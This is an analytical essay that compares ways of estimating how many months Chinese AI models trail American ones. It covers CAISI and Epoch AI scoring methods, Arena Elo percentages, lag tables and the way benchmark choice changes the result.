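# Estimating the US-China AI capability gap from indicators and industry testimony

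## What a capability gap is and why published estimates conflict

The US-China AI capability gap is the difference between what the best American and Chinese AI systems can do. Analysts express it either as a score gap, the difference in points between the two on a given date, or as a lag, the number of months since an American system first reached the best Chinese system's current level. Governments, investors and AI companies follow these figures, but there is no agreed method for producing them.

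Two prominent estimates from the spring of 2026 are hard to reconcile. On 13 April, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) released its annual survey of the field (MeriTalk, 2026). The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that the gap "has effectively closed", based mainly on a 2.7% American lead in a public vote on chatbot answers. On 1 May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its tests of V4 Pro, a new system from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) combined results from many tests on a single statistical scale and placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American leaders.

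Other estimates from the same weeks fell in between. On 16 April Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a US House committee that the best Chinese systems were "several months or more" behind (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). At the end of May Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI systems, calculated that the best freely downloadable systems, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best other systems by an average of four months since January. All of these estimates could be right, because they describe different quantities.

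### Models, training and the companies that build them

The systems are mostly large language models. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running it on enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its output. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, and about a fifth of that for R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 still scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's single scale of ability, so compute alone is a poor guide to ability when models are released nearly two years apart.

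A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, such as answering graduate-level science questions or fixing bugs in real software. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date, and the public frontier consists of the most capable released models.

Developers release models in two main ways. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers, and they never see the weights. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run it on their own machines. This difference affects how evaluators can measure a model's capabilities. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines it chose, with settings it controlled, whereas testers of a closed model depend on the developer for access.

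The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (the Claude models), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM), and TikTok's parent ByteDance (Seed). Most of the strong Chinese models are open-weight and most of the strong American ones are closed, so commentators often use the lag of open models to estimate China's lag. The two can differ, as in March 2026, when the top Chinese model in Stanford HAI's vote data, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored ten points above the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.

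### Four meanings of the gap

Most published figures, including the Stanford and CAISI estimates, compare the best *released* models of each country. Even this comparison doesn't produce a single number, because ability varies by field. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a model can catch up in programming but remain behind in other fields or overall.

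A different comparison includes models that developers have built but not released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes a model that Anthropic's staff had been using in an early version since 24 February. The company considered its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous for general release and gave access only to a limited set of partners. The headline figures from Stanford HAI and CAISI both left out this American model, which already existed when they were published and was, by Anthropic's account, well ahead of the company's best released model.

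How much this changes the estimate depends on what is being measured. The ordinary, backward-looking lag counts from the date American models passed the current Chinese level. As scaling01 notes, Mythos Preview doesn't change that date, because no Chinese model was near it. It does widen the score gap and lengthen the wait until a Chinese model matches the American best. Release dates can also understate the lag if American companies spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones do, because American models then reach a given level earlier than the public record suggests. scaling01 guesses that this adds about a month. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, and outsiders seem to know less about them.

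Some people use "the gap" to mean the difference in *resources* for building the next models: chips, money, electricity and skilled researchers. The United States has a large lead in computing; Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But China is ahead in electricity, and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky (2026) for *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* that energy is the input on which the United States is least competitive.

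Finally, the gap can refer to *use* across the economy. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level AI than about cheap models, wide adoption and putting AI into factories and robots. Which country leads in use can depend on the measure. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, but American companies earn far more from selling access to theirs. A free model can spread further than a better one that costs money, so both figures are weak evidence of which country has the more capable systems.

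The estimates examined here compare the best US and Chinese models, both released and unreleased. Resources are used as evidence about those models, particularly the ones outsiders cannot test. The estimates do not cover AI use across the economy.

These four meanings are not the only ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) prefer to ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They therefore separate the capability China produces with its own chips, people and data from the capability it derives from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation. An ordinary lag figure cannot show how much of China's capability depends on the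 United States, because it measures only the level a Chinese model has reached.

### Tests, indicators and testimony

Tests are the only direct measure of the capability gap. A tester gives several models the same tasks and compares the results, or asks people to choose between two models' answers. The website Arena uses the second method, and Stanford HAI's 2.7% figure comes from Arena. However, outsiders can rarely test a model that its developer hasn't released, and every result depends on the choice of tasks.

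*Indirect indicators* include compute, scientific publications, patents and the number and quality of researchers. They cover whole countries and go back many years, and some are relevant to models that do not exist yet. Their relation to capability is not fixed, so analysts have to establish it separately. The most useful indicators are also becoming harder to obtain. Heim told Ostrovsky that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have," and according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive models.

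*Testimony* is what executives, officials, experts and others who know the subject, or claim to, say about it, for example in interviews or before a legislature. It can be the only evidence available about an unreleased model or a company's plans. But personal and commercial interests distort testimony more than other kinds of evidence, and many of the best-known claims about the gap come from the heads of companies whose sales or regulation may depend on it.

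Real documents mix indicators with testimony. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview reports many test scores, but most outsiders could not repeat the tests, so readers who accept the scores are largely taking Anthropic's word for them. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 requires less trust because the model is open to inspection. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 looks about as good as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. While checking its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one benchmark, a set of hard science questions. This suggests that the disagreement comes more from the choice of tests than from misreported scores, though one reproduced result is weak evidence.

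### Who produces the figures

None of these sources can be assumed neutral, because a small circle of people makes, sponsors and circulates the numbers, and several of them work for companies on the American side of the comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* programme calls itself independent, and policymakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have cited it. Its supporting partners include Google and OpenAI. Its listed steering committee is mostly academic but includes members from Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The Anthropic member, Jack Clark, also writes the AI research newsletter *Import AI*. In issue 465, published in July 2026, Clark (2026) passed on an estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyberattack skills.

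CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls meant to keep advanced chips out of China. In 2025, CAISI announced its first study of DeepSeek's models under a headline about ["shortcomings and risks"](#).

CAISI reported there that the models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results and published the formula behind its scale, which makes its figure easier to check than most.

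Officials and companies can each use either a long or a short lag to support their case, so it is not obvious which estimate they would prefer. An official can present a long lag as proof that the chip controls work, or a short one as a reason to tighten them. A company can use a long lag to reassure investors, or a short one to argue against regulation that might slow it down.

Indicators have the same problem, though less visibly, because someone decides what to disclose and what to count. Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI more than twenty times higher in the United States than in China. According to Business Today, its report cautions that this probably understates Chinese spending, much of which passes through state-backed funds.

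### From patent counts to Kimi K3

In the 2010s, before there were general-purpose chatbots to compare, papers and patents were the obvious things to count, and China's rise was already visible in both. According to Business Today, the American share of the world's AI patents fell from 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1% in 2024, when China had about three-quarters. In 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan for AI development. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and again in 2023, and access to compute became central to the debate.

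For about a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, few people disputed that American models were well ahead. The current argument began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Within weeks, R1 had nearly matched the best American model in Arena's vote, and American technology shares had temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars. Government testers began publishing evaluations of Chinese models later that year. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models.

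Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios declared the American lead gone in the headline of its article *China just erased America's AI lead*, which reported that American executives and officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model well below the leading American ones at cyberattack tasks. By mid-September, K3 had slipped from third to ninth in one widely used ranking because American companies had released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

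The estimates have not converged since. On 9 October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record", in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

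## Converting test scores into months of lag

To convert test scores into a lag, CAISI and Epoch AI both put results from many benchmarks on one scale, find the best US and the best Chinese model on that scale at each date, and work out how much earlier a US model had reached the Chinese model's level. The lag depends on what the analyst counts as a tie and which date the analyst assigns to each model. These choices can double the lag without any change in the scores.

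### One scale for many benchmarks

Averaging percentages is a poor way to combine benchmarks. They differ in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them, so a model's average would depend on which tests it happened to take. CAISI instead uses a version of item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. The formula is:

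p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Raising θ by one multiplies the odds of success on every task, p/(1 − p), by e (about 2.7). A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

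CAISI chose this one-parameter form because it is simple and predicts well. It assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, which is probably not quite true.

CAISI also has to decide how much each test counts. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it weighted five domains equally (cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. Without such a rule, the largest benchmarks would dominate, because one cyber benchmark has 285 tasks while one mathematics benchmark has 30. But the rule is also a judgement. Of the nine benchmarks CAISI reported for V4, one tested abstract reasoning and three tested mathematics, so the single reasoning benchmark could count for as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

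CAISI publishes θ on an Elo scale, named after a chess rating system, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds (10^(460/400)). If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. On an easier task that V4 solves nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, and a user might not notice the difference.

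The published benchmark scores look closer than this. On the large cyber benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of tasks and V4 solved 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about five times V4's. This is partly because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If V4 solved 95% of the tasks in one half of a benchmark and 5% in the other, it would average 50%, and a model with 14 times V4's odds on every task would average only about 71%.

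V4's lag varied by domain. It trailed by five percentage points on a set of expert science problems and by 33 on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test. The 460-point figure averages these uneven gaps, so weighting the domains differently would change it.

### From points to months at CAISI

To convert the score gap into a lag, CAISI identified the US model that V4 most resembled, which was GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, eight and a half months later. CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's successive top-scoring models and compares the two lines, which puts the usual US lead at roughly eight months.

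If GPT-5 scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 in April 2026, the US frontier rose by about 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, equals about two weeks of progress. The margin covers chance variation on these benchmarks but not the choice of benchmarks, which matters much more.

CAISI did not convert its 2025 evaluation results into months of lag. In September it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three. In November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40.0% of a set of cyber challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

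CAISI's scores for Kimi K2 Thinking imply a minimum lag. The model scored below Claude Opus 4 on all three cyber and software benchmarks. Anthropic had released Opus 4 five and a half months before Kimi K2 Thinking came out, so the lag on those tasks was at least that long.

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber skills alone, it matched GLM-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The change from eight months to six may mean that China was catching up, but CAISI had also changed the test. The 15 benchmarks behind the July figure did not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly in May. Dropping a weak domain shortens the measured lag even if the models don't improve, and I see no way to separate the two effects using the published scores.

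### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from overall benchmark scores, whereas CAISI bases its scale on individual tasks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates all other models relative to these. To estimate the uncertainty, it randomly resamples the benchmark scores several hundred times and refits the scale each time. For recent leading models, the resulting 90% intervals are mostly three to six points wide.

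Every refit moves the scores a little. Between January and September 2026, OpenAI's o3 went from 146.76 to 147.06 and Kimi K2 Thinking from 145.05 to 146.11, although neither model had changed. The gap between them fell from 1.7 points to just under one, and a change of that size can alter the estimated lag.

Epoch AI and CAISI both place V4 just below GPT-5, with Epoch AI scoring it 149.2 on the ECI. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored 151.0, above both GPT-5 and its more expensive variant, GPT-5 Pro. The difference between the two Chinese models is within the margin of error, but it shows why the second step matters. CAISI's eight-month estimate is the lag of the best Chinese model it had tested.

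In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It measured each day's lag as the time since the leading US model had last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest lag occurred in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

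That maximum depends on the one-point allowance. Without it, on the September 2026 scores, the first Chinese model to score higher than the original GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

### Finished and unfinished lags

The lag can also be measured by how long each leading US model stayed ahead of every Chinese one. On Epoch AI's January scores, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking (145.26, July 2025) passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.03, March 2025) after four months. But at the end of 2025 no Chinese model had reached OpenAI's o3 (146.76, April 2025), so that lag was at least eight and a half months.

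The table applies the same question to every record-setting US model from September 2024 to March 2026, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| US model | Release | ECI | First Chinese model with a higher score | Release | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek R1 (139.7) | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | 25 Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
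| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | 25 Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
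| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 Jul 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 Sep 2026 | | Over 5.9 |

At the end of 2025, only the first three lags in the table were complete, and they averaged 5.1 months. The next three to finish were 9.4, 7.6 and 8.0 months. An average of only the completed lags is too low because the slow cases are the most likely to be missing.

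Epoch AI's day-by-day average avoids part of this bias. For each day that China had not caught up with o3, the average included the wait up to that day but not the wait still to come. It now omits the remaining wait for GPT-5.4 Pro and later US models in the same way.

Some entries are also sensitive to small score revisions. On the September scores, Qwen3-235B-Thinking beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.14 points, down from 1.23 in January. If the revision had erased that lead, the first Chinese model to pass Gemini would have been one that DeepSeek released at the end of September 2025, and the estimated lag would have been six months instead of 3.8.

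### Dates and ties

Many models have more than one possible date. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't sell access until 16 April 2025. China took 9.4 months to pass it if we count from the release, or 13.2 months if we count from the announcement.

Epoch AI used the April date, which seems right for comparing released models, since customers could not check the December version and OpenAI may have changed it before release. December is closer to when an American company could first build such a model. In either case, analysts should date both countries' models in the same way, because using the announcement of the US model and the release of the Chinese one overstates the lag.

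Open-weight models raise a similar problem, because developers sometimes sell access before they publish the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the programmer Willison (2026), reports that Moonshot began selling access to that model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measures the lag to the release of the weights and finds 64 days. Using 23 October instead would give 52 days. The later date suits a study of what anyone can download, but the earlier one better reflects what Chinese developers can do.

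A Chinese score usually falls between two American ones, so the analyst must also choose which American release to count from. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored above o1-mini and below o1 on the ECI. The lag is 4.3 months counting from the release of o1-mini, the last US model R1 had passed, and 1.1 months counting from o1, the first it had not. American companies presumably reached R1's level between those two releases, so the true lag should lie between the two figures. Epoch AI's published minimum of four months fits the longer count. Raschka uses the shorter one, counting from the first closed model that matched or exceeded the open one.

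Even so, Raschka's figure for R1 is 130 days, or 4.3 months. He uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. OpenAI released o1-mini and the larger o1-preview 130 days before R1. One of them apparently matched R1 on the Artificial Analysis scale, but both scored lower than R1 on the ECI. This difference in how the two scales rank a few models changes R1's lag by three months.

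### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models is the clearest case of one score gap converting to two different lags. Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind from January to May 2026, with an average score gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). But the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Epoch AI likened the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

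Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, meaning that the open model scores higher in fewer than 5% of random redraws of the data. A model can therefore "catch up" with a rival that is probably better. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

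Under the 5% rule, noisier data produce shorter lags, because wider error bars make it harder to show that the closed model is better. More recent closed models therefore count as matched. Four months is best read as the shortest lag the scores can support. The stricter estimate of six months is closer to what most readers will understand by a lag.

The remaining month or so probably comes from dividing by an average rate when the frontier rises unevenly. Between early October and mid-December 2025 it rose by almost 5 points, about four months' worth of progress at the average rate. Dividing by that rate overstates a lag that spans such a jump and understates one that spans a period of slow progress.

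The rate also depends on the period. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take 16 months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth nearly doubled from April 2024. A score gap in 2023 therefore represented a much longer lag than the same gap does now, and if the gap had stayed constant since then, China's lag in months would have shrunk.

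Readers also cannot safely compare points from different editions of the index. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months between open and closed models and a gap of around 7 points, which it compared to the distance between o3 and GPT-5. In the 2026 editions, those two models are about 3 points apart.

### What the AI Index's 2.7% measures

Stanford HAI's 2.7% figure is a difference in Arena scores, not a time lag. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

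This division is meaningless because an Elo scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores count. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any prediction, yet the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%. The same calculation with CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 would put the American lead at 57.5%, which is equally meaningless.

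A 39-point lead implies odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, that a voter prefers the higher-rated model, so Claude Opus 4.6 should win about 56% of its contests with the ByteDance model. The AI Index is right that the two are close in this sense. But the lead reflects which answers people prefer, and voters may not be able to tell which of two good answers to a hard question is correct.

The reported fall in this figure is also unreliable. The Next Web describes a drop from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in 2026, but the earlier numbers are differences in benchmark scores and the later one is a ratio of Elo ratings. The gap has narrowed since 2023, as the ECI also shows, but comparing these figures doesn't show by how much. To turn the 39 points into months, an analyst would need to find when a US model first scored 1,464 on Arena, using ratings calculated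 in the same way.

### When open models can stand in for Chinese ones

Several of the most frequently updated trackers compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country. They measure China's lag only if the best open model is Chinese, the best closed model is American, and no closed Chinese model is better than the open ones.

For 2023 and much of 2024 the first condition often failed. In late April 2024 the best open-weight model on the ECI was Meta's Llama 3-70B, at 122.6, while the best Chinese model, Yi-34B, scored 117.0. This helps explain why Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for open models between January 2023 and October 2025, but seven months for Chinese models over nearly the same period. Using the open-model figure for China would have understated the lag by more than half.

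Since 2025, the open-model lag has been a much better stand-in for China's lag. Epoch AI noted in January 2026 that the two closely resembled each other. The main complication is Alibaba's Max line. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max as available only through Alibaba's servers, and Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese model on the ECI in June 2026, may also be closed. Qwen3.7-Max passed Gemini 3 Pro in May, two months before the open-weight Kimi K3 did. When the best Chinese model is closed, the open-model lag overstates China's lag.

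Trackers that cover older models need extra care. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026), the GitHub user yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate lags for 23 record-setting open models. The longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. On the ECI, however, the same model scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then six months old, so DeepSeek V3's lag was at most six months.

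yaroslavvb suggests a likely cause: the index consists of today's hard benchmarks, on which older models score so low that their order is partly noise. The research firm SemiAnalysis avoids this by using a different set of benchmarks for each era and setting the best result in each to 100. By that method DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5, which makes them near equals and the lag about seven and a half months. The disadvantage is that scores from different eras no longer share a scale, so nobody can draw a single trend line through them.

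### Readings from late 2026

The latest ECI scores that cover both countries' leading models run to mid-August. The best Chinese model was then Kimi K3, at 157.3, about 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. At 14 points a year, that gap equals 4.4 months. Comparing release dates gives almost the same answer. K3, released in July, outscored a US model released on 5 February but did not outscore one released on 5 March, which puts the lag between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

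The agreement makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. K3 would have been seven months behind if its true score were at the bottom of that range, and less than three months behind if it were at the top. This calculation treats the US scores as exact, so the full uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Artificial Analysis produced two different score gaps for Kimi K3.1 Pro within six weeks. Willison reported that in late October the model scored 55 on the company's Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of every other American model. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime. Changes to the index may also explain some of the difference,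 since Artificial Analysis replaces some of its tests between versions.

For that reason, Raschka used a separate Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which allows comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days (about three months) earlier. Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, stood at 323 and was 177 days behind.

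K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by one day on each of the next 29 days. It will keep growing until a better Chinese model appears. A model's lag therefore rises steadily, whereas the score gap can jump overnight when an American company releases a new model, so headlines based on the score gap will swing more widely.

Three months is at the low end of the plausible range. Raschka counts from the first closed model to match the Chinese one, which gives the shorter of the two possible lags. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. CAISI estimated a lag of about six months in its most recent overall comparison, of GLM-5.2 in July. GLM-5.2 is an older model, and CAISI used a different set of tests, including one it keeps private so that developers cannot train on it.

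## Why different tests of the same models give different lags

DeepSeek estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by two months, while CAISI estimates eight. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at five months on short cyber tasks and at least seven on a long simulated attack. The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 vary just as widely.

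| Chinese model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | at least 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's claim about coding | 0.6 to 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber only | 4 |
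| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Some of this spread comes from the conversion into months, but most of it is already there in the scores.

### Who picks the tests

CAISI's results for V4 support both the short lag and the long one. According to DeepSeek's data, V4 was roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In CAISI's tests, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of nine benchmarks (three mathematics contests and a set of science problems) and came within a point of it on another. It lost the other four by five to 17 points. A developer could publish only those first five scores, all accurate, and give readers the impression of a two-month lag.

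The contrast is clearest in software engineering, where CAISI used one public and one held-out benchmark. In SWE-Bench Verified, the public one, models fix real bugs in popular open-source projects. V4 scored 74%, Opus 4.6 79% and GPT-5.5 81%. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, models rewrite a program in a different programming language. V4 scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%.

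GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times V4's on SWE-Bench Verified, 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2 and 4.5 times on PortBench. The PortBench ratio is approximate because that test gives partial credit. CAISI's formula assumes that a single ability underlies every score, which would make the three ratios roughly equal. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on tasks like those in SWE-Bench Verified, or V4 may be better at fixing bugs than at the other two kinds of task. CAISI used a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which only a few outside parties may have seen. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because V4 also did badly on CAISI's main cyber benchmark, which is public.

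CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones on which V4 did well. But an evaluator who knows where earlier Chinese models were weak can still choose benchmarks on which a new one is likely to do badly. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had already scored below Grok 4, an American model more than six months older. There is no evidence that CAISI chose its benchmarks because Chinese models had done badly on them, and ARC-AGI-2 is a standard test for American models too.

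Z.ai's assessment of GLM-5.2 also implied a shorter lag than CAISI's testing did. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the May tests, so GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind on that benchmark.

Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agent skills (carrying out many steps with software tools). None tested cyber skills or the handling of very long documents, and few tested advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

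Developers' claims sometimes hold up. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 mainly as a coding model. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, it ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent benchmark of difficult software projects.

### Public and held-out tasks

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, gives the best available estimate of how much the lag depends on whether a benchmark is public or private. Open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Counting only Chinese open models made little difference to the results from July 2024 onwards.

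The researchers divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points. For each step, they measured the lag between the first closed model to reach it and the first open model to do so, and they dated that lag to the open model's release. The method therefore leaves out levels that no open model has reached yet.

The study's method also tends to give longer lags than one that considers only an open model's newest level. Suppose closed models first reach 30% in January and 45% in June, and in October an open model jumps from 25% to 45%. The study would record lags of nine months for 30% and four months for 45%. Most other methods would report four months. The eight-to-ten-month figure therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's averages. The difference between public and private benchmarks is more informative, because the researchers measured both the same way.

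That difference may still be too large. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so open models' weakness in reasoning could be mistaken for an effect of privacy. To protect private tasks, some testers run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers a model's scores. Several of the private benchmarks were also not fully private. For example, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, which could have helped its models reach each level earlier. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the researchers had to decide which data points to reject. Claude Opus 4.7 decided first, and the researchers overruled some of its decisions.

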